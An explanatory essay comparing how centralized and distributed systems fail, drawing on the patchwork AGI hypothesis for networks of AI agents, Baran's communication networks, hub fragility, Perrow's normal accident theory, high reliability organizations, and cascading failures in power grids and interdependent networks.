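# How centralized and distributed systems fail, and what this says about networks of AI agents

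## What it means for a system to be distributed and to fail gracefully

In a distributed system, many connected parts share the work or the decisions, while in a centralized system the rest depend on one part for them. A village that gets all its electricity from one generator has a centralized supply and loses power when the generator stops. A national grid draws on hundreds of power stations, so most customers notice nothing when one of them stops.

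Engineers call it graceful degradation when a system loses function in proportion to the damage instead of failing all at once. This is the main benefit people hope to get from distribution, but they don't always get it, because connections between parts can also spread failures. In a cascade, one part's failure causes the next part to fail, and the total damage can be far larger than the original fault. Engineers, economists and sociologists have long studied whether a system of many connected parts fails more gently than one built around a single part, or only less predictably. AI developers now face the same question because they are building networks of AI agents, which are AI models that take actions over many steps, use tools and exchange messages.

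### The patchwork AGI hypothesis

In *Distributional AGI Safety* (December 2025), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can perform any task humans routinely perform, may first appear in a network of agents, none of which is general alone. They call this patchwork AGI. Most work on AI safety assumes instead that AGI will first arrive as a single system from a single developer.

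A group of AI agents might produce a financial report that no member could produce alone. A coordinating agent asks one agent to search for market news and company filings. Another extracts revenue and net income from the filings, a third runs code to find trends, and the coordinator writes the report. If enough such groups formed across enough kinds of work, the network as a whole could do what a general-purpose AI system does, even though nobody set out to build one.

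Tomašev and colleagues base their case largely on cost. The strongest models are too expensive for most tasks, so businesses choose cheaper ones that are good enough. This creates a market for specialist agents, with software that routes each task to a suitable one and shared communication protocols that let agents find and call one another. They also argue that single models have uneven abilities, but this argument has weakened. They wrote that most models could handle only software tasks of under three hours, whereas agents now often finish tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. The cost argument still holds, at least as long as specialists can charge less than generalists.

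Later works make related forecasts. *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, 2026) calls the idea of a single, giant mind "almost certainly wrong" and expects intelligence to grow "like a city". *What comes after AGI?* (Genewein, 2026) lists better coordination among agents as one of four routes from AGI to superintelligence, so networks could matter even if AGI first arrives as a single system. All of these authors were at Google or Google DeepMind, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent groups would be.

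If Tomašev and colleagues are right, a patchwork of agents would fail differently from a single powerful system, which its developer can test before release and switch off. There might be no clear moment when the patchwork becomes an AGI. Its skills could accumulate slowly, or jump when somebody introduces a better coordinator, and people might not recognize what had happened. After an accident, there might be no single agent that was fully responsible. Tomašev and colleagues propose layers of safeguards against these dangers and suggest that a network might even be easier to govern than a single AGI.

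### Number, decisions and variety

The word "distributed" conflates three separate properties of a system: how many parts it has, where decisions are made, and how much the parts differ.

In his 2017 essay *What Does Decentralization Really Mean*, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain platform Ethereum, separates three questions about a system: how many physical computers it has, how many people or organizations control them, and whether it would keep working if someone cut it in half. A blockchain is a ledger that many computers keep in common, under many controllers. But the computers must all agree on one state of the ledger, so Buterin calls it logically centralized. And if every computer runs the same software, a bug in that software affects all of them.

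The same holds for a thousand copies of one AI model. Each copy may choose its next action independently, but because they are all the same model, an input that fools one is likely to fool the others.

This matters for patchwork AGI because the hypothesis calls for agents with complementary skills. Tomašev and colleagues also count it as an advantage that agents may be copies of one base model, since copies are less likely to work at cross purposes. It is hard to have both in full, and current systems seem to rely more on copies. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), a Google DeepMind report, describes specialization in today's AI collectives as often superficial, with developers giving a general model a different prompt or a group of generalists dividing up the work. The gains in efficiency then often come from working in parallel. Agents will also meet agents from other companies. In *When AIs Become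 Unruly Swarms*, Bariach and Law (2026) expect an agent to sometimes face a copy of itself and sometimes an unfamiliar agent that serves other interests.

A system with many agents can make its decisions in one place or in many. *From AGI to ASI* covers both a market, in which agents coordinate through prices with nobody in charge, and a collective under central direction. Human organizations need layers of managers partly because one person can talk to only so many others, but an AI at the head of a collective might communicate with every member directly. The collective could then depend on that one AI, even if it had a million members.

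Each of these properties protects against a different kind of failure. Having many parts helps when one breaks by chance, but not when the system's only coordinator fails. Surviving that requires other places where decisions can be made. Only variety among the parts protects against a flaw common to all of them.

### Four measures of failure

Saying that a system "fails more gently" could also mean that it fails less often, that its failures are smaller, that people who know its parts can better predict what will go wrong and how badly, or that repairs take less time. A change that improves one of these can easily worsen another. Graceful degradation concerns only the size of the loss relative to the damage.

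Two arrangements can have the same expected loss but differ in how often losses occur and how large they are. Suppose one system has a 1% chance each year of a failure that loses 100 units (of money, say, or of working machines). Compare it with a hundred systems that each have an independent 1% chance each year of losing 1 unit. The expected yearly loss is the same, 0.01 × 100 = 1 unit for the single system and 100 × 0.01 × 1 = 1 unit for the hundred. The chance that all hundred small systems get through a year without a loss is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so some loss occurs in about 63% of years. The chance of exactly *k* failures is C(100, *k*) × 0.01^*k* × 0.99^(100−*k*), where C(100, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* systems out of a hundred. Adding up the terms from *k* = 10 onward gives the chance of losing 10 or more units.

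| | One system | A hundred independent systems |
|---|---|---|
| Expected yearly loss | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of some loss in a year | 1% | 63% |
| Chance of losing 10 or more | 1% | about 1 in 13 million |
| Chance of losing all 100 | 1% | 1 in 10^200 |

Which arrangement is better depends on whether the harm comes from large losses or from any failure at all. A firm that can absorb a loss of 3 but would not survive a loss of 100 should prefer the hundred small systems. It can also budget for them, because their total loss each year is usually close to 1, whereas the single system typically goes many years without a loss and then loses 100 at once. But if each of the hundred systems holds a copy of the same secret, and one leak is enough to do all the harm, the distributed arrangement is about sixty-three times as likely to cause that harm.

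The result also depends on the systems failing independently. If a single shared flaw brings down either all hundred systems or none, the right-hand column of the table becomes the same as the left-hand one. Paul Baran, an engineer at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, recognized this early. In *On Distributed Communications Networks*, Baran (1962) advises planners to choose spare parts so that disturbances appear "somewhat statistically independent for each redundant element added". If failures are fully independent, the chance that all the backups fail together can fall exponentially as more are added. For example, if each backup fails one time in ten, two fail together one time in a hundred and three one time in a thousand.

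The calculation leaves out predictability and repair because its hundred systems never interact. Agents do interact, and Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) raises the possibility that quirks harmless in a single agent compound into unwanted results across a system. Testing each agent alone would then not reveal the failure. Repair also becomes harder, because someone must first trace the harm back through a long chain of exchanges between agents.

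### Baran's network and the problem of hubs

Baran's larger study, *On Distributed Communications* (1964), made an early quantitative case for distribution. It examined how several hundred stations could keep communicating after an enemy attack, and compared three layouts. In a centralized network, every station connects to one central switch, so destroying that switch cuts off every station. A decentralized network joins several of these star-shaped networks into a larger one. It does not always rely on a single point, but losing a few switches can still destroy communication. In a distributed network, each station connects to several neighbors in a grid or mesh.

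Baran scored a damaged network by the percentage of its original stations that survived and stayed connected to the largest surviving group. He simulated an 18-by-18 grid of 324 stations, each with the same probability of being destroyed. If that probability is one half, about half the stations will be destroyed whatever the layout, so no network can be expected to score above 50%. This ceiling is a straight line when plotted against the probability of destruction. A network that follows the line degrades gracefully in the strict sense that it loses only the stations the attacker destroys.

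The simulated grids needed surprisingly few spare links to survive very heavy attacks. Baran measured redundancy as a multiple of the smallest number of links that could join all the stations. A redundancy of about three was enough to keep the loss of communication beyond the direct damage negligible, and adding more links helped little. An attacker could cut such a network in two by severing a line of 32 links. If each weapon had an even chance of success, doing so with better than 90% confidence would take 288 weapons, or nine per link.

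The curves also had what Baran called "sharp break-points". A grid withstood rising damage up to a certain level and then deteriorated rapidly. So even in this founding example, degradation is graceful only up to a threshold, and a network that has kept working through every attack so far may be close to that threshold.

Spare links alone were not enough either. Baran tested a network in which each pair of stations had three separate paths, fixed in advance, and communication suffered markedly even when stations or links were only slightly unreliable. The grid did better because its stations could use any path that remained after the damage. Simulations indicated that they could find good paths by local rules, with no central control point for an enemy to hit. Baran's network thus had many parts and spread decisions among them. The model had each station fail separately and left out errors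 common to all the switches, so it did not test the value of variety.

In Baran's grid no station matters much more than another. Many networks that grow without a plan instead develop a few hubs, on which unusually many other parts depend, because newcomers tend to connect to whatever already has many connections. In *Error and attack tolerance of complex networks*, Albert, Jeong and Barabási (2000) studied how hubs affect a network's tolerance of damage. They generated two kinds of network, each with 10,000 nodes and 20,000 links. In one kind the nodes had roughly equal numbers of links, and in the other a few hubs had very many. They then removed nodes, either at random or starting with the most connected, and measured the average length of the shortest path between two nodes.

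In the network without hubs, paths grew steadily longer as nodes disappeared, and it made little difference which nodes went first. In the network with hubs, losing 5% of nodes at random left the average path length unchanged, because most nodes had few links and a random loss almost always hit one of those. Removing the most connected 5% doubled the average path length.

Albert and colleagues also tracked when each network broke apart. The network without hubs did so once about 28% of its nodes were gone. Under random losses, the network with hubs shrank slowly as single nodes dropped off, and had no such breaking point short of extreme damage. When the hubs were removed first, it broke apart at about 18%. Real networks were more fragile still. On a map of 6,209 of the networks that make up the Internet, removing 2.5% at random had no effect on path length, but removing the most connected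 2.5% more than tripled it, and removing around 3% this way broke the Internet map apart. The review *Statistical mechanics of complex networks* reports a similar pattern in food webs, which should hold together until about 95% of species disappear at random, but collapse after losing about 20% if the most connected species go first.

A network with hubs therefore degrades more gracefully than an evenly connected one when nodes fail at random, but it is more fragile when failures concentrate on the hubs. A network of agents could develop hubs in the same way if most agents came to rely on one popular coordinator or model supplier. Assuming random failure is also optimistic, because it gives a hub the same chance of failing as any other node, whereas a real hub may attract more attackers and carry more work.

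Both studies also leave out the load that a failure shifts onto the remaining parts, so the loss of one part cannot overload another in either model. Baran counted two stations as connected whenever a path existed between them, however much traffic it already carried. Albert and colleagues deleted nodes without adding work to those that remained.

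## Normal accident theory and the problem of who should be in control

Baran's simulations, like those of Albert and colleagues, removed parts from networks whose links were all known. Charles Perrow, a sociologist at Yale University, studied systems with links that even their designers had overlooked. This work began with a paper on the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania, and grew into *Normal Accidents* (1984, revised 1999). Perrow argues that some systems will eventually have a serious accident however hard people try to prevent it, because several small failures will combine in a way nobody foresaw.

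### Three Mile Island

Perrow sorts accidents by how their failures are connected. In a component failure accident, the failures follow a sequence that designers anticipated, as when a crane's cable snaps and the load lands on a boiler. In a system accident, or normal accident, several failures interact in a way that nobody anticipated. Perrow calls these accidents normal because the risk of them is inherent in the system, not because they happen often.

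System accidents are a small minority of accidents. *Book Review*, a detailed summary of the 1984 edition, gives Perrow's estimates for American nuclear power. Plants reported about 3,000 unusual events a year, of which perhaps 10% were accidents and the rest minor incidents. Only 5% to 10% of the accidents, or 15 to 30 a year, were system accidents. Very few of the accidents, system or otherwise, hurt anyone.

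At Three Mile Island, water in a high-pressure primary circuit carried heat away from the reactor core. It passed this heat to a secondary circuit, where water boiled and drove a turbine. On March 28, 1979, four things went wrong within thirteen seconds:

1. The pumps in the secondary circuit stopped, probably because about a cup of water had leaked from a seal and caused a false control signal. The secondary circuit no longer drew heat from the primary one.
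2. Emergency pumps started, but they were pumping against closed valves. Maintenance workers had shut the valves two days earlier, and a repair tag hid one of the two lights that might have alerted the operators.
3. As heat built up, the reactor shut itself down, though its core went on producing heat. A relief valve opened to reduce the pressure in the primary circuit, then stuck open.
4. A light on the control panel indicated that the valve had closed. In fact it showed only that the valve had received the signal to close.

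The first two failures caused the rise in pressure that opened the relief valve. The third let cooling water escape, and the fourth hid the leak. As the pressure fell, water around the core turned to steam, which misled the operators about how much water was left. The plant had no direct gauge for the water level in the core, so the operators watched a tank that was supposed to stay half full of steam to absorb shocks. It seemed to be filling with water. They had been trained to prevent this, because with the tank full, a shock could burst the pipes. So they cut back the emergency cooling water when the core needed more.

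The valve stayed open for 140 minutes and released about a third of the coolant. Hydrogen from overheated fuel rods exploded 33 hours into the accident, with about half the pressure the containment building could withstand. In the encyclopedia entry *Accidents, Normal* (2001), Perrow writes that over half the core melted, and that all of it might have if somebody who arrived about two hours in had not seen what was wrong. Three of the four failures had happened before, and the operators could easily have handled any one of them on its own.

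### Interactive complexity and tight coupling

Perrow explains such accidents by two properties of a system. The first is interactive complexity, which means that parts can affect one another in ways that designers did not plan and operators cannot see. A chemical plant, for example, may use waste heat from one process to warm another, so a fault in the heat exchanger disrupts both, and operators must sort out two sets of symptoms. Perrow calls the interactions on an assembly line linear, because a breakdown in the middle does not interact unexpectedly with one near the end.

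Parts can also interact simply because they are close together, even when nobody designed a connection between them. The tanker *Dauntless Colocotronis* scraped a sunken wreck in the Mississippi, and the gash happened to be where an oil tank met the pump room. Oil seeped through the pump room into the hot engine room, evaporated and exploded.

Most interactions are linear even in the most complex systems. According to *Book Review*, interactions may be 90% linear in systems prone to system accidents, compared with 99% in others. But the number of possible combinations grows much faster than the number of parts. A plant with 1,000 parts has 499,500 pairs of parts and about 41 billion groups of four, so its designers could never check them all.

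The second property is tight coupling, a lack of slack that lets a disturbance spread before anyone can step in. In a tightly coupled system, processes cannot be delayed, their steps must follow a fixed order, there is only one way to reach the goal, and there are few spare supplies or people. Designers have to plan every backup in advance, whereas people in a loosely coupled system can often improvise one. For example, a university that loses a teacher can find a substitute or move the course to another term.

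Coupling and complexity vary independently, so Perrow plots them on a chart with four cells. The table gives an example for each cell and the form of control that follows from Perrow's argument.

| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| **Tight coupling** | Dam: centralized control | Nuclear plant: needs both centralized and decentralized control |
| **Loose coupling** | Post office: either can work | University: decentralized control |

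A dam can fail disastrously, but engineers can understand what is happening to it. A university has many unplanned interactions, but people usually have time to deal with them. In a nuclear plant, operators may neither understand what is happening nor have time to deal with it.

### The control dilemma

Tight coupling favors centralized control. A disturbance spreads too fast for people to confer, and only those at the top can see the state of the whole system. If the operators of one section act on their own, they may upset another section before anyone can correct them. The response therefore has to be immediate and coordinated, so usually somebody plans it in advance and everyone else follows the plan.

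Interactive complexity favors decentralized control, because nobody can write instructions for an unforeseen failure. The people closest to the failure are the most likely to notice that the readings make no sense, and they need the freedom to investigate and improvise.

A system with both properties needs operators who obey immediately but also stop to question their orders. Perrow considers this combination difficult and perhaps impossible. At Three Mile Island, operators made the accident worse by following the rule about the tank, which was a form of centralized control because people elsewhere had set it in advance. But a plant where operators dropped safety rules whenever a reading looked odd would probably be dangerous too.

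Perrow found that risky systems were usually too centralized, which designers and managers tend to prefer. In Project Mercury, the first American program to put people in space, engineers wanted automatic systems and ground controllers to do nearly everything. The astronaut was largely a test subject. The conflict over who should be in control grew worse as mysterious interactions kept appearing.

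The only solution Perrow saw was to redesign such systems to need less of one kind of control, which usually made them less efficient. American power reactors were scaled-up versions of a naval design. Canadian reactors were reportedly safer and more forgiving than these, but far less efficient.

### Why backups can make a system more dangerous

Engineers usually deal with unreliable parts by adding backups. Perrow objects that every backup adds parts, which create new interactions. He cites E. W. Hagen, an editor of the journal *Nuclear Safety*, who traced the danger of several components failing together to the complexity of the designs. Engineers had often added that complexity to prevent this kind of failure.

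A backup can also fail for the same reason as the part it protects, or because that part has failed. The space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in 1986, had a second rubber ring behind the one that sealed a joint in its booster rocket. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues point out in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (2009) that the failure of the first ring led to the failure of the second. Baran's arithmetic for independent backups therefore did not apply. The second ring had also made managers more willing to launch in cold weather.

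In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, the political scientist Scott Sagan (2004) extends this worry about behavior, warning that adding guards could make nuclear sites less secure. Each guard may assume that another will act, and managers may treat the extra protection as a reason to take more risks.

Backups also don't help when no component has failed. As Leveson and colleagues recount, the Mars Polar Lander spacecraft crashed although its legs, engines and software all worked as specified. Unfolding the legs produced a brief signal, which engineers knew about and considered harmless. The software treated the signal as proof of landing and shut down the engines too early. Perrow assumes in his definitions that an accident begins with a failure, so this case suggests that interactive complexity is even more dangerous than he claimed.

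### Breaking up concentrations

Perrow's *The Next Catastrophe* (2007) nonetheless called for vast decentralization. Unlike adding a backup, dividing a system into separate modules removes connections. In the essay *Getting to Catastrophe* (2012), Perrow explains that a failure in one module need not spread to the others and that engineers can test each module by itself. A modular system can have as many parts as an integrated one and still have fewer hidden interactions.

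*The Next Catastrophe* is also about how much harm an accident can do, whatever its cause. Perrow argued that natural disasters, industrial accidents and terrorist attacks were becoming more destructive because of three kinds of concentration. Industry stored more hazardous material in one place, more people lived in risky areas, and a few organizations held more power over finance, transport and communications. He thought society should abandon any system that could not be divided, and he believed this was true of existing nuclear plants.

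The 1984 gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, shows why concentration matters. It killed between 4,000 and 10,000 people. Perrow reports that the US government later counted 17 releases in the United States over twenty years that could have been as deadly but were not, because other conditions were missing, such as a large population nearby with no warning. Many small plants might well have more leaks in total than one large plant, but each leak would release less gas.

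Small units can absorb failure in other ways too. Perrow compares the giant textile mills of nineteenth-century New England with the small firms around Philadelphia. Philadelphia firms often closed, but their workers moved to nearby firms that had orders. A New England mill could employ most of a town, so a downturn or a fire there did far more damage. But foreign competition and cheaper labor in the southern states eventually wore down the textile industry in both regions.

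Perrow also came to think that the links between systems were looser than *Normal Accidents* had suggested. Before the year 2000, people feared that computers unable to handle the new date would set off a worldwide chain of failures. Extensive repairs prevented many failures, and those that occurred were isolated. Perrow took this as evidence that the theory applies better to single, hard-wired systems, such as a nuclear plant, than to a loosely connected network with many alternative paths.

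### High reliability organizations

Researchers centered on the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, asked why some organizations run hazardous technology for years with very few accidents. Their main examples were aircraft carriers and air traffic control. In *High reliability organizations* (2019), the philosopher Daniel Little repeats Sagan's list of traits these organizations seem to share: leaders who put safety first, several independent channels for communication and decisions, continuous training, learning from near misses, and freedom for the people closest to a danger to respond to it.

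These researchers answer Perrow's dilemma by arguing that an organization can be centralized at some moments and decentralized at others. On an aircraft carrier, the chain of command runs routine operations, but even the lowest-ranking sailor can stop a landing. Long training in common procedures helps people respond in compatible ways when there is no time to ask for orders.

Leveson and colleagues doubt that local authority works generally. The sailor has authority only to call off a landing, which is almost always safe on a carrier with little traffic around it. At a busy airport, a pilot who calls off a landing may fly toward a plane taking off from a crossing runway, and there have been near misses like this. Local authority is therefore safest when people can take an action that will not cause trouble elsewhere. Otherwise they need information about the whole system, which Perrow said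 they would lack.

The examples are also less demanding than they look. Engineers made air traffic control loosely coupled by dividing the sky into sectors and keeping planes far apart. The researchers observed carriers in peacetime, when commanders could delay flights in bad weather. In both cases safety was a main goal and the technology changed slowly, whereas most companies must also compete and innovate. The researchers also chose organizations for their good records, so they could not show that organizations with bad records lacked the same practices. The research shows only that careful organizations can do well when they have some slack.

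### Sagan's test

Sagan's *The Limits of Safety* (1993) tested both theories by comparing how well they explained accidents and near misses in the American nuclear weapons system. This was a hard case for Perrow, because the military had strong reasons to avoid an accidental nuclear explosion or war, and had avoided both.

One was a false alarm in November 1979, when screens in several command centers showed a massive Soviet attack. According to *Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024), a study of military software accidents, data from a training tape had entered the warning system just as a circuit briefly failed at a ground station, an unlikely coincidence. The military put about a thousand nuclear missiles on low-level alert.

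Perrow describes another false alarm, which came from a faulty 46-cent chip. A device at the warning headquarters constantly sent test messages in the same format as a real warning, with the number of missiles set to zero. The chip changed the zero to a two. This interaction was hidden because headquarters had no screen showing what it was sending out, much as the operators at Three Mile Island could not see what their valve was doing. But staff knew the alarm was false because independent satellites and radar had detected no missiles, and this kept the alarm from doing more harm.

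Sagan concluded that normal accident theory explained the record better, and added two reasons why organizations fall short of the high reliability ideal. People can attend to only part of what matters, especially when conditions are uncertain. Groups within an organization also protect their own interests, so the organization often fails to learn from its accidents or learns the wrong lesson.

Leveson and colleagues reply that the near misses can support either side, because they may show how lucky the United States was or how well its defenses worked. The absence of a catastrophe cannot settle the question, since Perrow also expects catastrophes to be rare. Sagan's evidence is stronger against the narrower claim that organizations with enough at stake will reliably learn from their mistakes.

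### Measuring complexity and coupling

Researchers have not agreed on how to measure Perrow's two properties. Hopkins (1999) argues in *The limits of normal accident theory* that the definitions are too vague to show which accidents the theory covers. Leveson and colleagues add that Perrow gives each industry a single rating, although two plants in the same industry can have very different designs. Perrow admitted in a footnote that he might have rated some systems as complex and tightly coupled partly because he knew they had accidents, which would make the argument circular.

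Perrow's chart matches accident rates poorly. It places aircraft and nuclear weapons among the complex, tightly coupled systems, yet airliners rarely crash and no nuclear weapon has ever gone off by accident. Mining is lower on the chart but very dangerous. Leveson and colleagues also cite oil refineries and chemical plants as dangerous kinds of manufacturing that contradict Perrow. This last example is mistaken, because the chart separates chemical plants from most manufacturing and places them with the complex, tightly coupled systems.

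Perrow can also reply that the chart shows what kind of accident to expect, not how many. On this view, miners die in ordinary component failure accidents. But this reply makes the theory harder to refute, because a system accident would count as support, while a long period without one would show only that such accidents are rare.

A fairer test would measure the complexity and coupling of many plants with similar hazards and then compare their accidents. Perrow cites Wolf and Berniker (1999), who devised such measures for the petroleum industry and found support for the theory. Their work answers the objection that complexity and coupling can't be measured, but only for that industry.

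Leveson and colleagues think Perrow is right that complexity makes accidents more likely, but wrong to call them inevitable in a particular industry. Engineers can often choose how tightly to couple a system. Perrow would partly agree, since he notes that most systems have become simpler or looser over time and recommends redesign.

### Accidents with known causes

Many accidents that look like system accidents had causes that somebody already understood. In 1991, a Patriot missile defense system failed to stop a missile that killed 28 American soldiers in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia. Its software lost precision when it ran for a long time without a restart. According to Ding, specialists knew of the error and had written a correction, but they gave it low priority because they did not expect crews to leave the system running for so long.

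Ding finds a similar pattern in other cases. In 1988 the warship USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people, after its crew reported that the climbing plane was descending. An engineer had argued in the 1970s for a display showing how fast an aircraft's altitude was changing, but the ship had none. In 2017, ten sailors died when the USS *John S. McCain* hit a tanker. Crew members on the *McCain* had found the touch-screen steering so troublesome that they regularly switched it off. Ding blames a development process in which sailors and soldiers tried the software only when it was too late to change the design.

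Perrow's defenders can accept all of this. Perrow says that the disasters at Bhopal, Chernobyl and Fukushima were not normal accidents, because managers had ignored warnings or failed to take basic precautions. Ding also finds one case that fits the theory quite well. In 2003, Patriot radars operating close together produced false missile tracks while following the same aircraft, and a Patriot battery shot down an American jet. But if so few accidents are normal, Hopkins has a point that the theory covers only a very small category.

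Downer (2010), in *Anatomy of a Disaster*, offers a different defense by arguing that warnings stand out only in hindsight. Before an accident, a stuck valve or a hidden light looks like any of the countless small faults in a working plant. This does not excuse the failure at Dhahran, where specialists had identified the error in advance, but it is more convincing for Three Mile Island. In Control Global's *What Caused the Three Mile Island Accident?*, a control engineer argues that better controls and training could have prevented the accident and lists a remedy for each step, but the engineer already knew which steps to look at because the accident had happened.

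Still, people can make a combination of failures less likely without foreseeing it. If an accident requires four independent failures, halving the chance of each makes the accident one sixteenth as likely. Routine maintenance and better displays can therefore make system accidents much rarer, even if they cannot rule them out.

Hopkins also thinks the theory is of little use for policy, but Perrow's recommendations are fairly concrete. He would make dangerous plants smaller, move them away from cities, loosen the links between their parts, and close those that remain too dangerous. For example, he sees no engineering need to keep pools of spent nuclear fuel on top of reactors, where a single power failure could endanger both. Separating them would limit the damage from both system accidents and ordinary component failures.

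## Power grids, where a lost part shifts its load to the rest

Perrow's advice to loosen the links between parts is hard to follow in a power grid, because the links let one power station cover for another. But when a transmission line shuts down, the power it was carrying moves almost instantly to other lines and may overload them. Baran's model and that of Albert and colleagues left out this effect.

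### How one failure overloads the rest

Suppose three identical lines run from a power station to a city, and each can carry up to 85 units of power. On an ordinary day each carries 50. If one fails, the other two share its load and carry 75 each, so the city keeps its power. On a hot day demand rises, and each line carries 60. If one fails then, the other two would have to carry 90 each, which is above their limit, so both shut down and the city loses all its power.

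The threshold is two thirds of 85, or about 57 units per line. If one line fails below that load, the city keeps all its power, but above it the city loses all its power unless somebody reduces demand in time. Without that reduction, the system does not degrade gracefully at any load, because losing a third of the lines never means losing a third of the power.

If *n* identical lines share a load equally, each needs a capacity of *n*/(*n* − 1) times its normal load for the rest to survive the loss of one. That means 50% spare capacity with three lines but only about 11% with ten, so spreading the load over more lines reduces the spare capacity needed. But these margins cover only one lost line. If two fail at once, the rest become overloaded and fail as well.

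*Distribution of blackouts in the power grid* (Kornbluth, Cwilich and colleagues, 2020) describes the usual safety standard, the N-1 criterion, which requires a grid to keep operating safely after losing any single line. The three lines meet this standard on the ordinary day but not on the hot one. All three work normally on both days, so an operator who checked only for broken lines could not tell the difference.

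Real lines do not share power equally, because power flows along every available path in proportions set by the physics of the grid. Lines also take time to fail. An overloaded line heats up, expands and sags, and it may not shut down until it touches the ground or a tree. If the load falls before then, the line can recover.

Motter and Lai, in *Cascade-based attacks on complex networks*, apply the same reasoning to networks with thousands of nodes. In their model, every node sends one unit to every other node along the shortest path. A node's load *L* is the number of shortest paths that pass through it, and its capacity is

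*C* = (1 + α) × *L*,

where *L* is the load when the whole network is working and α is the fraction of spare capacity. In the three-line example, α is 0.7 on the ordinary day and about 0.42 on the hot one. When a node fails, the traffic through it takes new shortest paths. Any node whose load now exceeds its capacity fails too, and the calculation repeats until no node is overloaded.

Motter and Lai removed a single node from a network of about 5,000 nodes with a few hubs. Removing a random node usually did little damage. But when each node could handle only 20% more than its normal load (α = 0.2), removing one of the most heavily loaded nodes cut off more than 3,000 others. Even when every node could handle twice its normal load (α = 1), the largest connected group shrank by more than 20%. Albert and colleagues had needed to remove a few percent of all nodes, rather than one, to do serious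 damage. In a network where every node had exactly three links, no cascade occurred even with α as low as 0.05.

Their result for the power grid of the western United States is more surprising. The grid's 4,941 nodes have fairly similar numbers of links, so it has no extreme hubs by the usual measure, but their loads are much less even. Removing one of the most heavily loaded nodes left less than half the grid connected, even with α at 1, whereas removing the nodes with the most links caused no such collapse. A map of the links would therefore not show which nodes are dangerous to lose. *Nonlocal effects and counter measures in cascading failures* (2015) uses a version of the model in which lines fail instead of nodes, and concludes that a local view is not enough to judge the effect of losing a line. This makes Perrow's dilemma harder, since the people closest to a failure may not be able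 to see where the overload will appear.

### How often large blackouts happen

Carreras, Dobson and colleagues studied records of real blackouts and found that blackout sizes follow a power law, as Kornbluth and colleagues recount. Under a power law, multiplying the size of a blackout by a given factor always divides its frequency by the same amount. In a simple model of cascades, for example, the chance that a blackout exceeds a given size falls with the square root of that size, so multiplying the size by 100 divides the chance by only 10. Large blackouts are therefore far more common than they would be if the parts of a grid failed independently.

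The simple model is a branching process, in which each failure causes *b* further failures on average. If *b* is below 1, a single initial failure leads to an expected total of

1 + *b* + *b*² + *b*³ + … = 1/(1 − *b*)

failures. The total is 2 when *b* is 0.5, 10 when it is 0.9 and 100 when it is 0.99, so small changes matter a great deal once *b* is near 1. At exactly 1 the sizes follow a power law. Above 1, many cascades still die out early, but the others spread until they have taken down a large fraction of the grid.

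Carreras and colleagues suggested that grids drive themselves toward this critical point, because growing demand uses up spare capacity while companies strengthen the lines that have caused trouble. Kornbluth and colleagues are not convinced that anyone has explained how this would work. When other researchers simulated this growth and repair, they got far fewer large blackouts than a power law would give. Kornbluth and colleagues think it more likely that companies compromise between safety and cost, paying to prevent catastrophic blackouts but accepting smaller ones, which keeps *b* slightly below 1.

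Some other simulations produce no power law, only very small blackouts and very large ones. Kornbluth and colleagues found that the outcome depends on how much spare capacity the lines have, how the network is laid out and how quickly overloaded lines fail. They simulated two models of the western American grid, both built to meet the N-1 criterion. When all overloaded lines failed at the same moment, the largest blackouts typically took out about 40% of the lines. When only the most overloaded line failed before the power flows readjusted, they took out about 6%. A pause between failures can make a cascade much smaller, even if nobody intervenes.

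The N-1 criterion mainly made cascades rarer. Across four simulated grids, removing two random lines overloaded other lines in only about 3% of runs. But in most of these grids, some of the cascades that started became very large. A grid that meets its safety standard and has had a good record for years can therefore still have a huge blackout.

### Connecting one network to another

A grid can also get help from neighboring grids, but their failures may then spread to it. *Suppressing cascades of load in interdependent networks* (Brummitt, D'Souza and Leicht, 2011) studies this trade-off with a model in which grains of sand stand for load. Grains fall one at a time on random nodes. When a node holds as many grains as it has links, it topples and passes one grain along each link, which may make its neighbors topple too. A small fraction of the grains disappears on the way, so the sand cannot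 pile up forever.

In one model, researchers joined two networks of 2,000 nodes each and varied the share of nodes with a link to the other network. Raising this share from 0.1% to about 7.5% cut the chance of a cascade overloading more than half of one network by 70%, because the neighboring network usually absorbed the load it received. Beyond that point the chance rose again, because more links let load return to the network it came from, and each new link raised the capacity of the nodes it joined, so the system held more load that could spread in a cascade.

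Across the two networks together, the largest cascades grew as links were added. This was mostly because of the extra load, since these cascades barely grew when the researchers redirected existing links toward the other network instead of adding new ones. Small cascades in each network also became more common. The owner of one grid might therefore build links that protect that grid from large blackouts but make the worst blackout in the whole region larger. Two owners might also disagree about how many links to build. When one network had less capacity than the other, its large cascades were rarest with about 5% of nodes linked, while the stronger network's were rarest with about 30% linked.

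Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues reached a gloomier conclusion in *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (2009) because they studied a different kind of link. *Cascading Failures in Complex Networks* (2020) calls it a dependency link. It makes one node fail whenever the other does, and it carries no load that a neighbor could absorb. For example, a power station may need a computer to control it, while the computer needs electricity from the station.

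Buldyrev and colleagues paired every node in one network with a random node in another. A node worked only if its partner worked and it was still connected to the main body of its own network. Removing some nodes from the first network disabled their partners in the second. This cut off other nodes in the second network, which disabled their partners in the first, and so on.

A single network with random links, averaging four per node, falls apart only after losing 75% of its nodes. A pair of such networks that depend on each other collapses after an initial loss of about 39%, according to the formula that Buldyrev and colleagues derive. The collapse is abrupt, with about 31% of the nodes in each network still working just before the threshold and almost none just after it.

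Hubs made the paired networks more vulnerable to random failures, although Albert and colleagues had found that hubs made single networks more resistant to them. A hub could fail because its partner in the other network, a poorly connected node, had been cut off. Someone who tested each network separately might therefore choose the wrong design for the pair.

These results assume that every node depends on exactly one partner, has no backup supply, and stops working as soon as it is disconnected from the main body of its network. Real dependence is usually partial. The 2010 review *Catastrophic Cascade of Failures in Interdependent Networks* reports that the collapse becomes gradual when the coupling between networks is weak. Backup batteries in a control center weaken the coupling until they run out.

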